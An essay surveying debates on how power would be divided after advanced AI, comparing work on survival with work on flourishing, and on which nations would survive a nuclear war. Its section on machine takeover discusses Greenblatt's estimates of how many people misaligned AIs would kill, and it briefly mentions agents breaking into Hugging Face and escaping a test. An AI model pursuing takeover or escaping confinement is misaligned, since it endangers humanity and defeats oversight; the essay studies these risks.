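Rudolf Laine, a writer on AI, made a different argument a year before the galaxy debate. Alexander discusses it in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Laine asks why states treat their citizens well. He credits moral progress and wealth in part, but he thinks people underrate states' self-interest. Since the Industrial Revolution, a strong state has needed skilled workers, and therefore schools. It has also needed a prosperous middle class to buy things and enough freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs to work. States that neglected these needs fell behind.

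People also have leverage because others need them. Workers in an important industry can strike, and soldiers can refuse orders. Citizens can correctly argue that if the government invests in them, the country will be stronger in ten years. If AI runs the economy and the armed forces, people lose all of this leverage. The rulers Laine imagines wouldn't need their subjects for anything, whereas even a feudal lord needed his peasants alive to work the land.

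A universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to every citizen, would keep people fed only for as long as whoever controlled the state chose to pay it. Laine wants people to secure decent treatment while they still have something to bargain with. He also notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in liberal democracies, so most people would start without much say.

Laine expects money to become more powerful at the same time. Today, money is not a reliable way to get the best talent. Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX, and funded it much better for most of its history, yet SpaceX is far ahead. If anyone who could afford the computers could run copies of the best AI researcher or engineer, rich incumbents would no longer lose to gifted outsiders. Laine also doesn't expect politics to reduce the inequality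 later, citing a history of inequality which found that large reductions in the past came from total war, revolution, state collapse or plague, and almost never from deliberate policy.

Many readers took this for a complaint about rich and poor, so Laine added a note explaining that he is concerned with humanity's position as a whole. Two countries of equal size might have machines do all the work and capital that earns 40% a year. If one shares half its output equally among its citizens and invests the rest, it grows by 20% a year. If the other gives its citizens a tenth, it grows by 36%. After 20 years the second economy is about twelve times as large. The first country has no internal inequality, but its people may still have to choose between accepting less and living at the mercy of their neighbour.

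Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They think redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, because nobody would need high pay as a reason to work hard. They also argue that people can gain power from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. AI may put weapons such as engineered viruses within many people's reach. They hope some imaginative arrangement could give ordinary people enough power to demand a say without letting them cause a global catastrophe. They compare this to physical fitness, which people used to get from work and began going to the gym for when work no longer provided it.

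This doesn't really answer Laine. The power to spread a disease is an alarming basis for a constitution, and a government that no longer needed its people would have a strong incentive to take that power away from them. Still, Trammell and Patel agree with him that democracy won't survive by default and that somebody has to work out in advance how to keep it.

### Alexander's narrow shoreline

Alexander takes Laine seriously but isn't convinced. He gives eight reasons for doubt in Astral Codex Ten, and the first is that AI may kill everyone. The one he calls "pretty likely" is that governments will step in. They could insist that AI systems obey the state over the company that made them, and voters who tolerate billionaires today might not tolerate ones who never die and don't work.

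Some of his other reasons are more speculative. The world has about 3,000 billionaires and the galaxy has about 400 billion stars, so plutocrats who wanted to settle the galaxy would need many colonists and might have to offer them good terms. Rich and poor might live on different worlds and never meet. People alive now would have centuries to invest even a modest basic income, so the sharpest inequality could be between them and everyone born later.

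He also looks for things worth doing now. He liked OpenAI's structure from around 2020, which capped investors' returns at a hundred times their stake and left the rest to a non-profit, and he wanted people to resist the company's plan to abandon it. He thought campaigning for a wealth tax was nearly hopeless, because powerful politicians were already trying and failing. His best suggestion is a polite letter from the White House asking AI companies to make their models side with the government over the company when the two conflict. Sending it would take almost no effort and, if it worked, might matter for a very long time.

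A year later, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he was much less patient with people's worries about where they would rank. He says you'll be fine even on the "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty, where oligarchs take everything. He reasons that because Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, your worst case there is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

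If these are the last years in which anyone can get rich, they are also the last in which anyone can do something that will be remembered. Christians still honour St Veronica for handing Jesus a cloth, but nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year. Alexander would rather his readers supported a cause, made art or discovered something than tried to own a slightly bigger moon.

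This advice is hard to fault for a software engineer with savings, but it is less reassuring about everyone else. One man's pledge of a tenth of his fortune tells us little about the other people who might end up in charge, and somebody who lives on a gift has no remedy if the giver changes his mind. Alexander's posts leave room for some work on how power will be divided, especially where it takes little effort, but treat the whole problem as secondary. The right amount of work depends on how wide the shoreline is, and he keeps it narrow partly by expecting governments to stay in control and answer to voters, which Laine's argument gives us reason to doubt.

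### Does inequality matter if everyone has plenty?

Mowshowitz asks why anyone should care that one person has a million dollars and a nice flat while another has the Andromeda galaxy, and what you would do with the galaxy if you had it. In *Dos Capital* he cites a recent review in *Nature* which concluded that economic inequality doesn't equate to poor mental health or well-being. Patel disagrees. He thinks it would be wrong for the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page to own galaxies even if everybody else had a real income of $10 million a year.

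Patel and Mowshowitz are unlikely to settle that by argument, because only Patel objects to the inequality itself. But Mowshowitz accepts that great wealth soon becomes power, which is a better reason to worry. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to tell people that technology billionaires weren't interested in tilting elections, bribing officials for pardons or buying up the news media. Graham says he can no longer claim that because he has now seen all three, though he thinks it is still rare.

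In the argument about plenty, Mowshowitz is indifferent to other people owning galaxies only if politics stays stable, and extreme inequality is one of the things that might make it unstable. One of his readers argued that property rights don't last long when much of the population feels it has no stake in them. Another repeated his remark about not minding who owns the galaxies and attributed it to a "Man About To Be Killed By His Galactic Neighbors".

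Mowshowitz himself expects massive redistribution if voters keep control. If they don't, whoever has taken over will decide whether to redistribute, and help for people without capital becomes charity. In either case, what people receive depends on who is in control, so the abundance matters less than it first seems.

### Would human owners stay owners?

Kulveit's objection is more basic, since he doubts that human owners would remain owners at all. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, he criticises economists for assuming that one or two facts about the world will change while everything else stays the same, and he cites Trammell's essay as an example. He points out that property is often a row in a database run by a state or a company, so assuming stable property means making assumptions about who governs.

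Kulveit also doubts that people would go on knowing what they wanted. Parents can usually change a five-year-old's preferences, sometimes by manipulation but often just by explaining the consequences or showing the child something new. AI systems that understood the world far better than adults did might be able to change adults' preferences in the same way. People could then keep their legal rights and still spend their money as a machine had taught them to. Kulveit thinks the law might have to protect adults' minds much as it now protects children, but he isn't sure that would work.

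*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) offers a rough historical test by comparing future humans with Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Within 100 to 200 years they were minor players at best. The valuable capital was in factories and railways, and much of the growth came from new firms that began small and reinvested their profits, so outsiders like the aristocrats had little chance to buy in.

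Investors can't rely on spreading their money across the whole economy to keep up, because even now no fund can buy a share of every start-up. Trammell and Patel use this limited access to private companies to explain why rich people would outpace poor people. It could also explain why humans fell behind machines, if AI systems ran and partly owned the new firms.

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about the aristocrats. Some pointed out that the heirs of noble families are still rich on average, and others replied that this average counts only the families that survived. The aristocrats had to rely on managers and workers with interests of their own. One commenter argued that if AI were strongly aligned and as capable as its competitors, owners of a given share of capital would have the same share of the world's workers and entrepreneurs devoted to their interests, and would probably keep most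 of their share of capital.

That reply is partly right, but it also matters what the AI is aligned to. Kulveit gives the example of a rich philanthropist who sets up a foundation for scientific progress, has AI systems run it and leaves people out of the decisions because he considers them less reliable guardians. The foundation keeps its patents and reinvests its income forever. If the philanthropist later changes his mind, he may find that he can't alter it. The AI would be doing what a human had asked, but no human could use the wealth any more. With enough such foundations, people could end up owning almost nothing even though every AI had followed its instructions.

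## How the two kinds of work compare in expected value

Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone, and that any survivors may share power badly, still has to decide where the next researcher or the next million dollars should go. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) compared the two problems by how much value is at stake in each. He concluded that improving the futures in which people survive is "in the same ballpark of priority" as making sure they survive.

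His model has two quantities. Surviving, or S, is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. Flourishing, or F, is the expected value of the future if people do avoid one, as a share of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future, V, is then

V = S × F

MacAskill and Trammell define these terms more exactly in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025). A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well you think things could go. An existential catastrophe is anything that, by 2100, has almost guaranteed a future worth no more than 0.1% of that. A permanent dictatorship worth 0.05% of the best feasible future would therefore count as a catastrophe, while one worth 1% would count as survival with a very low F, even if the same number of people lived under both. They also assume in their model that nothing people do now changes the risk of catastrophe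 in later centuries, and that F is above zero.

### Solving either problem completely

MacAskill takes S to be 0.8 and F to be 0.1, which is close to what he believes. The future is then worth 0.08, or 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise S to 1 and make the future worth 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Ensuring that survivors reached the best feasible future would raise F to 1 and make the future worth 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

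Solving survival would add (1 − S) × F in expected value, and solving flourishing would add S × (1 − F). These expand to F − SF and S − SF, so flourishing is the larger problem exactly when S is greater than F.

That holds even without optimism about survival. If F is 0.1 and catastrophe has a 50% chance, solving flourishing gains 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, nine times the 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 gained by solving survival. Solving survival gains more only when the risk of catastrophe exceeds 90%. If survival has a 5% chance, for example, solving survival gains 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, about twice the 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 gained by solving flourishing.

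People who put prevention first often disagree with MacAskill about F as well. Some expect an aligned superintelligence to take humanity most of the way to the best future. If F is 0.9, survival is the larger problem even for someone who shares MacAskill's view of the risk (0.18 against 0.08). For the pessimist, it is about 170 times larger.

MacAskill's low figure for F rests on a demanding idea of what the future could be. He says people asked to describe utopia tend to picture a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of what we want now. He thinks the gap between that utopia and the best feasible futures could be far larger than the gap between today and that utopia. In *Better Futures*, the series his essay introduces, he and Fin Moorhouse compare reaching such a future to sailing to an island that may be small and far away. Someone who thinks that ending poverty, disease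 and tyranny would achieve most of what matters will choose a much higher F, and no forecast about AI can show that they are wrong.

### Comparing the next bit of effort

Nobody is in a position to solve either problem completely, so what a donor or a researcher needs to know is how much a little more work would achieve. Suppose that a unit of effort could add a to S or b to F. Spent on survival, it gains a × F. Spent on flourishing, it gains b × S. Survival work wins when

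a/b > S/F

On MacAskill's numbers, S/F is 8, so survival work has the higher expected value only if a team can add more than eight percentage points to S for every point it could have added to F. For the pessimist, S/F is 0.5, so the team needs to add only a little more than half a point to S for every point it could have added to F.

This treats every percentage point as equally hard to gain, which seems unlikely. If catastrophe is nearly certain, several things probably have to go right before anyone survives, and fixing one of them won't help much. If survival is nearly certain, the remaining risks may be the hardest to reduce. One way to allow for this is to assume that effort shifts the log-odds of survival. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. For example, a probability of 80% means odds of four to one. A small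 shift of size d in the log-odds changes p by about p(1 − p)d, which is largest when p is one half and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1.

F is a share of value and not a probability, but it also runs from 0 to 1 here, so the same formula can serve for both. If a unit of effort shifts the log-odds of S by α or those of F by β, survival work gains αS(1 − S)F and flourishing work gains βSF(1 − F). Survival work wins when

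α/β > (1 − F)/(1 − S)

That threshold is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 on MacAskill's numbers and 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95, for the pessimist.

Forethought prefers a third assumption, that a unit of effort removes some percentage of the remaining shortfall, 1 − S or 1 − F. The thresholds then equal the ratios between the whole problems. The table shows how many times more effective survival work has to be under each assumption.

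| Beliefs | Effort adds percentage points | Effort shifts log-odds | Effort removes a share of what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0.8, F = 0.1 | 8 | 4.5 | 36 |
| S = 0.5, F = 0.1 | 5 | 1.8 | 9 |
| S = 0.05, F = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

So two people who agree about S and F can still disagree by a factor of eight about how much better survival work has to be. The choice of model also matters to the pessimist, for whom survival work has a two-to-one advantage if effort adds percentage points but nearly none if effort shifts log-odds. For example, doubling the odds of survival raises S from 5% to about 9.5%, which makes the future worth about 0.0095. Doubling the odds for F instead raises it from 10% to about 18%, which makes the future worth about 0.0091.

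Nobody knows which version is closest to the truth, and the closest version may differ between kinds of work. The formulas show how large a difference in effectiveness it would take to change the answer, but not how effective either kind of work is.

### How likely is survival?

MacAskill says many people share his view that survival is likely, and he cites forecasters and a survey of AI researchers. But in a footnote to *Better Futures* (2025), he concedes that he doesn't discuss how likely survival is.

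The commonly quoted figures measure different things. Around the time of the series, the forecasting site Metaculus put the risk of human extinction this century at about 4%, and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, put it at about 1%. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe of any kind at about 16%, which converts directly into an S of about 0.84. The two extinction forecasts only set upper limits on S, of about 0.96 and 0.99, because they leave out the possibility that people survive as the permanent subjects of a machine.

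Forethought considers values from 0.65 to 0.99 reasonable for S, and from 0.5 to 0.01 for F. Across these ranges, flourishing is between 1.9 and 9,801 times as large a problem as survival. MacAskill and Trammell settle on roughly 100 times.

These estimates are getting old. Ord published his in 2020, and the superforecasters gave theirs in 2022, long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Critics of the series also pointed out that people who have spent years on alignment tend to be more pessimistic than general forecasters. This is weak evidence that the risk is higher, since people who already found AI frightening were more likely to enter the field, though one would expect some of them to leave if the optimistic arguments were good. But the risk would have to be very high to reverse MacAskill's comparison of scale. If F were 0.1, flourishing would still be the larger problem even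 for a forecaster who moved from 16% to 60% after the events of this summer.

### Would a rescued world be worth as much?

The argument so far assumes that a world saved from catastrophe would go on to be as good as any other. Trammell argues that it probably wouldn't, because a world that needs saving is likely to be badly run in other ways.

Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run one, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%, the same as in MacAskill's example. If you prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that you live in the badly run world is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.02), or 95%. The future you have saved is therefore worth 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk would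 gain 0.0038, compared with 0.02 in the simple model.

The effect could also work in the opposite direction. If great intelligence takes very little computing power, AI will probably arrive faster and be more dangerous, but a civilisation that survived could do more with its resources. MacAskill and Trammell mention this and think the first effect is stronger, though they call this debatable.

The example seems too gloomy for AI. A world might be in danger because alignment is a hard technical problem, which doesn't imply that its people are foolish or corrupt. If governments then agreed to slow down and the world survived, they would have shown an ability to cooperate that could help with later problems too. The discount should also be smaller for pessimists, because someone who already thought catastrophe 95% likely learns very little about the world from hearing that one was coming.

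*Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*, a LessWrong post, describes a different difficulty for pessimists. If you expect to die, the futures in which you survive must be strange. Perhaps terrorists wrecked the data centres, or somebody used AI to stage a coup, or civilisation collapsed and people lost most of what they knew. Flourishing work helps only in those worlds, which are hard to plan for.

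Part of the difficulty is that these strange worlds differ so much. Suppose humanity would go extinct if governments behaved with ordinary good sense. People might then survive because governments were unusually wise and heeded early warnings, or because they were unusually foolish and fought a nuclear war over something else first. Shifting power from AI companies to governments would probably help in the first case and do harm in the second. The upheaval that prevented extinction may also have undone the laws that reformers passed beforehand.

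Supposing that people survive can change even moral beliefs. Someone might think that if machines can't match human intelligence, humans are probably special and animals therefore matter less. Survival is more likely if machines can't match us, so in the post's example, supposing survival lowers this person's credence that animals matter as much as humans from 59% to 34%.

The post concludes that people shouldn't focus on flourishing when survival is unlikely, even if the best futures are hundreds of times better than middling ones. It allows for an exception where survival depends on luck that changes nothing else, such as the random numbers a company uses to start training its model. The surviving worlds would then look quite ordinary. This seems to explain fairly well why pessimists put prevention first even when the simple thresholds are close to even. The argument is less decisive against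 studying relative strength, because coups, sabotage and collapse are the events that would redistribute power. But the researcher would have to guess which of them will happen, or find advice that holds up in all of them.

### Neglect and tractability

Besides scale, MacAskill compares how neglected each problem is and how tractable it is, meaning how much progress extra work would produce. Multiplying the three gives the good that another dollar or hour would do.

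He expects survival to attract more and more attention, because most people don't want to die. US government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. At that value, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all by 0.1 percentage points. They spend far less than that now, but fear could lead them to spend more. Very few people care as much about whether anyone puts distant stars to good use. Forethought guesses that flourishing is between 10 and 100 times more neglected than survival. Some neglected questions are part of popular topics. For example, many people worry about autocracy, but very few work on preventing military coups carried out with AI.

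MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his position, and it is why he claims only that the two kinds of work are comparable. The main difficulties are these:

- A single company can pay for alignment research and a single country can stockpile masks. Rules about space or the rights of AI systems need agreement between many governments.
- Some people will resist. Owners of AI systems, for example, would lose money if the systems had rights.
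- Some questions arise late in the transition, when AI systems will do most of the thinking, so early human work may turn out to be irrelevant.
- New fields take years to grow. MacAskill and Trammell thought in August 2025 that work on the most neglected questions made more sense if human-level AI was at least three years away.

They doubt that many worthwhile problems are ten times less tractable than a typical one. If each doubling of resources solves a tenth of a typical problem, a problem that much less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same progress. They find the history of alignment more persuasive. Ten years ago it looked hopeless, with almost nowhere to work and almost nothing to fund, and they were sceptical about it too. Researchers made it tractable by studying small versions of the problem in the models they had. People could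 do the same for space by working on who may mine asteroids, which governments will have to decide fairly soon.

That history is more encouraging about building a field than about getting results. Alignment now has dozens of organisations, yet in 2026 the best-funded AI company in the world still couldn't keep its agents confined to a test. If flourishing work follows the same path, it may attract many researchers before it changes anything.

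Forethought guesses that flourishing work is between 10 and 100 times less tractable than survival work, so that tractability and neglect roughly cancel out. Multiplying the guesses, with scale at 100, makes flourishing work between 10 and 1,000 times better than survival work. MacAskill doesn't claim this, and his caution looks wise given how rough the guesses are. For the pessimist, who puts scale at 0.47, the same ranges make flourishing work between about a twentieth as good and about five times as good as survival work. To justify ignoring flourishing, the pessimist must also argue that the surviving worlds would be too strange to plan for.

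Others have found the case more persuasive than MacAskill does. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who now works for Forethought, reported in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026) that the series had "pretty dramatically" changed his mind about the best thing to do.

### The 2025 debate and the meaning of extinction

A few months before MacAskill published the series, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good, spent a week debating almost the same question. Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, scheduled the debate for 17 to 23 March on the statement "On the margin, it is better to work on reducing the chance of our ...". Users placed themselves on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and could attach their reasons.

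The trouble came from a footnote that defined "our" as belonging to all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including AI. Under that definition, if a superintelligence killed every human and went on to settle the galaxy, "we" would have survived. Preventing that would count as improving the future, and so would most alignment research, though its supporters would expect it to count as ensuring survival.

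William Kiely complained that the footnote completely changed the meaning of the statement. He ignored it and voted in fairly strong agreement. Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted the footnote and voted the other way, even though he thought the risk from AI deserved the most attention. So two people who cared a great deal about AI risk appeared on opposite sides. MacAskill had warned that the word "extinction" would cause confusion, and he expected few people who properly understood the statement to agree with it.

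Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, suggested revising the definition of extinction so that a world of conscious, morally valuable digital minds would count as survival, while a takeover by an unconscious AI would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt disliked building a moral judgement into the definition. He asked how it would classify the takeover if the AI had a small amount of moral value in one component.

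The definition also explains some very large gaps between people's estimates. A user called finm put the chance of extinction this century, as the footnote defined it, far below 1%. Greg Colbourn put the chance of extinction within five years above 50% unless people acted to prevent it. He expected that the AI that wiped out humanity wouldn't matter morally, so in his view its survival didn't make the outcome any better. Two people could expect the same takeover and still give estimates this far apart.

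Whether AI successors count as survivors depends partly on what their minds are like and partly on how much loyalty we feel to humanity. A utilitarian who cares equally about all conscious beings might regard happy machines as a perfectly good continuation of civilisation, much as each human generation gives way to the next. Matthew Barnett thought the extinction of all intelligent life, including AI, was extremely unlikely over the next few decades, and he preferred to work on a good transition to artificial life. Most people would presumably count the death of all humans as the worst possible failure, however happy the machines were. MacAskill's model measures value, which avoids choosing a species but makes S depend on what someone thinks an AI's life is worth.

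Other voters mostly argued about tractability. Nick Laing doubted that anyone could steer politics or economics decades ahead, and asked for an example of future-focused work from 20 years ago that still mattered. He thought preventing a single disaster was much more realistic. Zach Stein-Perlman was hopeful about the very best attempts to improve the future, but expected most of the work people would actually do to be confused or doomed. Tremlett noted that many visions of the future he would have found acceptable a century ago would probably look bad to him now, while most moral views favour avoiding extinction.

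Several voters doubted that the future would be good at all. They worried that people might treat conscious machines as they now treat farm animals. If F is negative, raising S makes the expected future worse. MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is not negative. For someone who doesn't share that assumption, improving F comes first, because survival is worth having only if F is positive.

jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, thought the forum shouldn't have held the debate in public. Few actions clearly help with one aim and not the other, he argued, and most work on existential risk helps with both. Arguing about whether to trade extinction against other goals would only make the movement look out of touch. One contributor to *Existential Choices Debate Week*, the forum's page for the event, agreed about the overlap and thought that activities serving both aims did more for the future than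 those that served only one.

In the model, a project that adds a to S and b to F gains about aF + bS. With MacAskill's numbers, a project that adds one percentage point to S and a tenth of a point to F gains about 0.001 from the change in S and 0.0008 from the change in F. MacAskill's list of ways to improve the future includes slowing the explosive growth in AI abilities, which many people who put prevention first also want.

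### Flourishing is more than relative strength

MacAskill's argument does not show that people should debate who will be strongest among the survivors, because F covers everything that makes one surviving future better than another. His examples of promising work include preventing a few people from concentrating power, giving AI good values of its own, and making better decisions about space and the rights of digital beings. Preventing the concentration of power is clearly about relative strength, and decisions about space are partly about it. The other examples mostly concern what people and machines do with power once they have it.

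Humanity could divide the galaxies equally among people and still fill them with conscious machines that suffer, which would make F terrible. One person could also own nearly everything and use it wonderfully, though few people would want to rely on that.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason why the division of power might matter a great deal. They think a future could go well even if only some people have the right values, provided those people can bargain with everyone else. Under a single ruler, they would have nothing to bargain with. Patel objects to the inequality itself, whereas on this argument it matters because it would leave everyone but the ruler unable to bargain.

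A debate has value only if it changes the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inquiry into who will control AI has a one in a thousand chance of raising F, the value of the future if we survive, from 10% to 11%. If S, the probability of survival, is 0.8, the expected gain is 0.000008. The same people could do as much good by lowering the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 12,500. If S is 0.05, they would need to lower it by only 1 in 200,000. Calling the inquiry a waste implies that its members could lower the risk by at least that much, which is plausible for a good alignment researcher but doubtful for a tax economist. Forethought itself says that a person's skills should often decide which problem to work on, and that for many people working on survival will still be the better choice.

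Work on relative strength is also harder to call neglected than work on flourishing as a whole. Few people lobby on behalf of digital minds, but political parties, companies and armies already spend enormous effort on who gets what. Much of that effort is zero-sum. Ozzie Gooen raised this during the debate week, noting that if utilitarians captured 5% more of the universe for their aims, everyone else would have 5% less. He was scared of teaching other communities to think the same way, and preferred that people study much of this privately. Research that helps one country overtake another raises F only if the first country would use its power better than the second, and each country will believe that it would use power better than the other.

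## Catastrophes that some people survive

Relative strength matters after a disaster only if some survivors are still in charge. A superintelligence that took over would either kill people or rule them, and it would hardly matter which country had once been the richest. But if a country started a nuclear war because it was losing the AI race, billions of people could die while others still had governments and armies and eventually started new AI projects.

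### If machines take over

People who put prevention first often expect a misaligned superintelligence to leave no survivors, as the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests. An AI with no use for people could kill everyone just by expanding its industry.

Ryan Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no reason to keep people alive would kill them, but he thinks most AIs would have at least a slight reason. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die in expectation and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so a very weak preference for doing so might be enough. That preference could come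 from training, or another civilisation that cared about humans might compensate the AIs for keeping them alive. He puts the chance of at least a weak preference at about 85%. He also sees about a 20% chance that a weak preference wouldn't be enough, because the AI might be impatient, compete with other AIs, or never get round to acting on it.

Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and their topic very speculative. One reader who shared many of his intuitions put the chance of an AI caring about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. The reader argued that developers who could make an AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, doubts the middle of Greenblatt's range. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back rather than let growing industry kill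 them.

Whether people would survive an AI takeover matters enormously to those who would live or die, but it does little to justify studying the survivors' relative strength. Greenblatt uses "takeover" to mean that the AIs hold effectively all power. They might keep people in a shelter after ruining the rest of the planet, or keep them only as software copies of their brains. The citizens of a former superpower would then depend on the AIs as completely as everyone else.

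Redwood Research's notes point out that failed AI takeover attempts could also kill many people, for example through a pandemic, and that weaker AIs might need to kill more people to win. If humans defeated the AIs after such an attack, a country that had closed its borders in time could become much stronger relative to the others.

### If countries fight over AI

War is the clearer case of a partial catastrophe. In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) imagines that the country losing the AI race starts a nuclear war. Smoke from the fires blocks sunlight, causing a severe nuclear winter in which harvests fail and the world's population quickly falls below one billion.

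OscarD wants to know how such a war would affect the distant future because some ways of reducing the danger from AI could make war more likely. Talks between the United States and China about AI standards would probably help with both problems. But aggressive sabotage of a rival's AI project could give safety researchers more time and also increase the risk of escalation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sabotage would lower the chance of a permanent AI catastrophe by five percentage points and raise the chance of a nuclear war by ten. If a future without either disaster has a long-term value of 1, the lower AI risk adds 0.05 to expected value. If the civilisation that recovered from the war would be 90% as good as the one it replaced, the extra risk of war reduces expected value by 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, and sabotage does more good than harm. If it would be only 40% as good, the reduction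 is 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, and sabotage does more harm than good. This leaves out the billions of deaths, which many people would consider reason enough to refuse. But a government that did weigh the long term would need some idea of who would rebuild and what they would value.

### Would democracy come back?

The philosophers Nick Beckstead (2015) and MacAskill (2025) expected a recovered civilisation to have worse values and institutions than ours. OscarD thinks they were too confident.

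One of their reasons is that a war might destroy democracies in particular. Beckstead feared that a catastrophe in especially important areas could greatly weaken open societies relative to authoritarian ones. OscarD replies that China and Russia would suffer terribly too. He expects the least affected places to be Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa, which are unusually democratic. He based this list partly on language models' answers, but published research points to several of the same places.

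MacAskill also calls the present level of democracy "fairly contingent", meaning that there would probably be less of it if history ran again. OscarD mostly agrees, and expects a recovered world to be somewhat less democratic than today's. But he thinks it matters less how many surviving communities become democracies than whether the first one to industrialise and spread across the world is a democracy. Inclusive political institutions seem to help long-run growth, which gives democracies an advantage. And if rebuilding takes decades or centuries, Australians and New Zealanders will probably remember that they used to vote and want to vote again.

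To find out how often democracy has appeared independently, OscarD had the AI model Claude compile a list of 74 major civilisations. Claude scored how democratic each one was and how much earlier democracies had influenced it, and OscarD quickly checked the borderline cases. He counted about four independent origins: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois, and Tlaxcala in what is now Mexico. He concluded that if more than a few dozen separate societies survived a collapse, at least one would probably develop some democratic elements.

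A rough calculation supports him. Four cases out of 74 is about 5%. If 36 societies each independently had that chance of becoming democratic, the probability that at least one would do so is 1 − (70/74)³⁶, or about 86%. If two of the four cases turned out not to count, the probability would fall to about 63%.

The evidence is weak, as OscarD says. A language model chose the civilisations and rated how democratic they were. Many of the 74 influenced one another, so they aren't independent samples. Survivors of a modern war would also start with libraries and memories that the Iroquois didn't have. OscarD thinks industrialisation might have produced democracy even without ancient examples. And one democracy among 36 societies might lose to a neighbour with a larger army.

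MacAskill expects survivors to be "less cooperative, less trusting, less impartial, and less morally open-minded", but OscarD expects their moral values to be about as good as ours. He thinks ruthless people might do well at first by looting, but cooperative communities would probably survive better over several years. People would also remember much of today's morality, such as the belief that slavery is wrong. The war might make them more careful with dangerous technology, or it might make countries even more suspicious of each other.

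In a reply to the post, the forum user Denkenberger raised a more serious problem. Even if democracy and good values would eventually return, a damaged world might first fall under a global totalitarian government that nobody could remove. Or people might build advanced AI while their values were still worse than today's, and the AI could make those values permanent. *Odds of recovering values after collapse?*, an earlier forum post, separates the recovery of technology from the recovery of values, and Denkenberger's worry depends on which comes first. If rebuilding the AI industry took 100 years and restoring democracy took 200, democracy might return too late.

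### Who could feed themselves

Several teams have tried to estimate which countries would still have enough food after a nuclear war. The peer-reviewed study *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) combined models of crop losses with figures for how much food each island nation produces. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu appeared the most resilient.

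The table gives the food each country would produce, in kilocalories per person per day, for different amounts of soot in the upper atmosphere. An all-out war between NATO and Russia might produce 150 million tonnes. People need about 2,200 kilocalories a day to avoid losing weight. The figures come from Boyd and Wilson's own summary, *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*. They later revised some numbers slightly during peer review, but their main conclusions stayed the same.

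| Country | Before the war | 27 million tonnes of soot | 150 million tonnes of soot | Extra people it could feed at 150 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 11,463 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 7,837 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 6,868 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,935 | 2,939 | 231,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,153 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
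| Indonesia | 4,670 | 4,227 | 1,854 | None (44 million too many to feed) |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 2,241 | 979 | None (61 million too many to feed) |

The great powers would do far worse. In the same modelling, 150 million tonnes of soot would cut food production by 97% in China, 98% in France, 99% in the United States and almost 100% in Russia. With 27 million tonnes, the losses would be 59% in both China and the United States, 73% in Russia and 30% in France.

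Researchers disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would produce. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, cites one team's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, and another team's prediction of much less soot and a milder outcome. Boyd and Wilson treat the crop losses as close to the worst case and mention an estimate of about 30 million tonnes of soot for such a war. In Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*, the food-security researcher Deepak Ray called the modelling useful but said it needed to better capture the complicated ways countries grow crops.

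The amount of soot would affect which countries came out strongest. Indonesia couldn't feed its people at 150 million tonnes, but at 27 million tonnes it would produce nearly twice the food they need. It has about ten times as many people as Australia.

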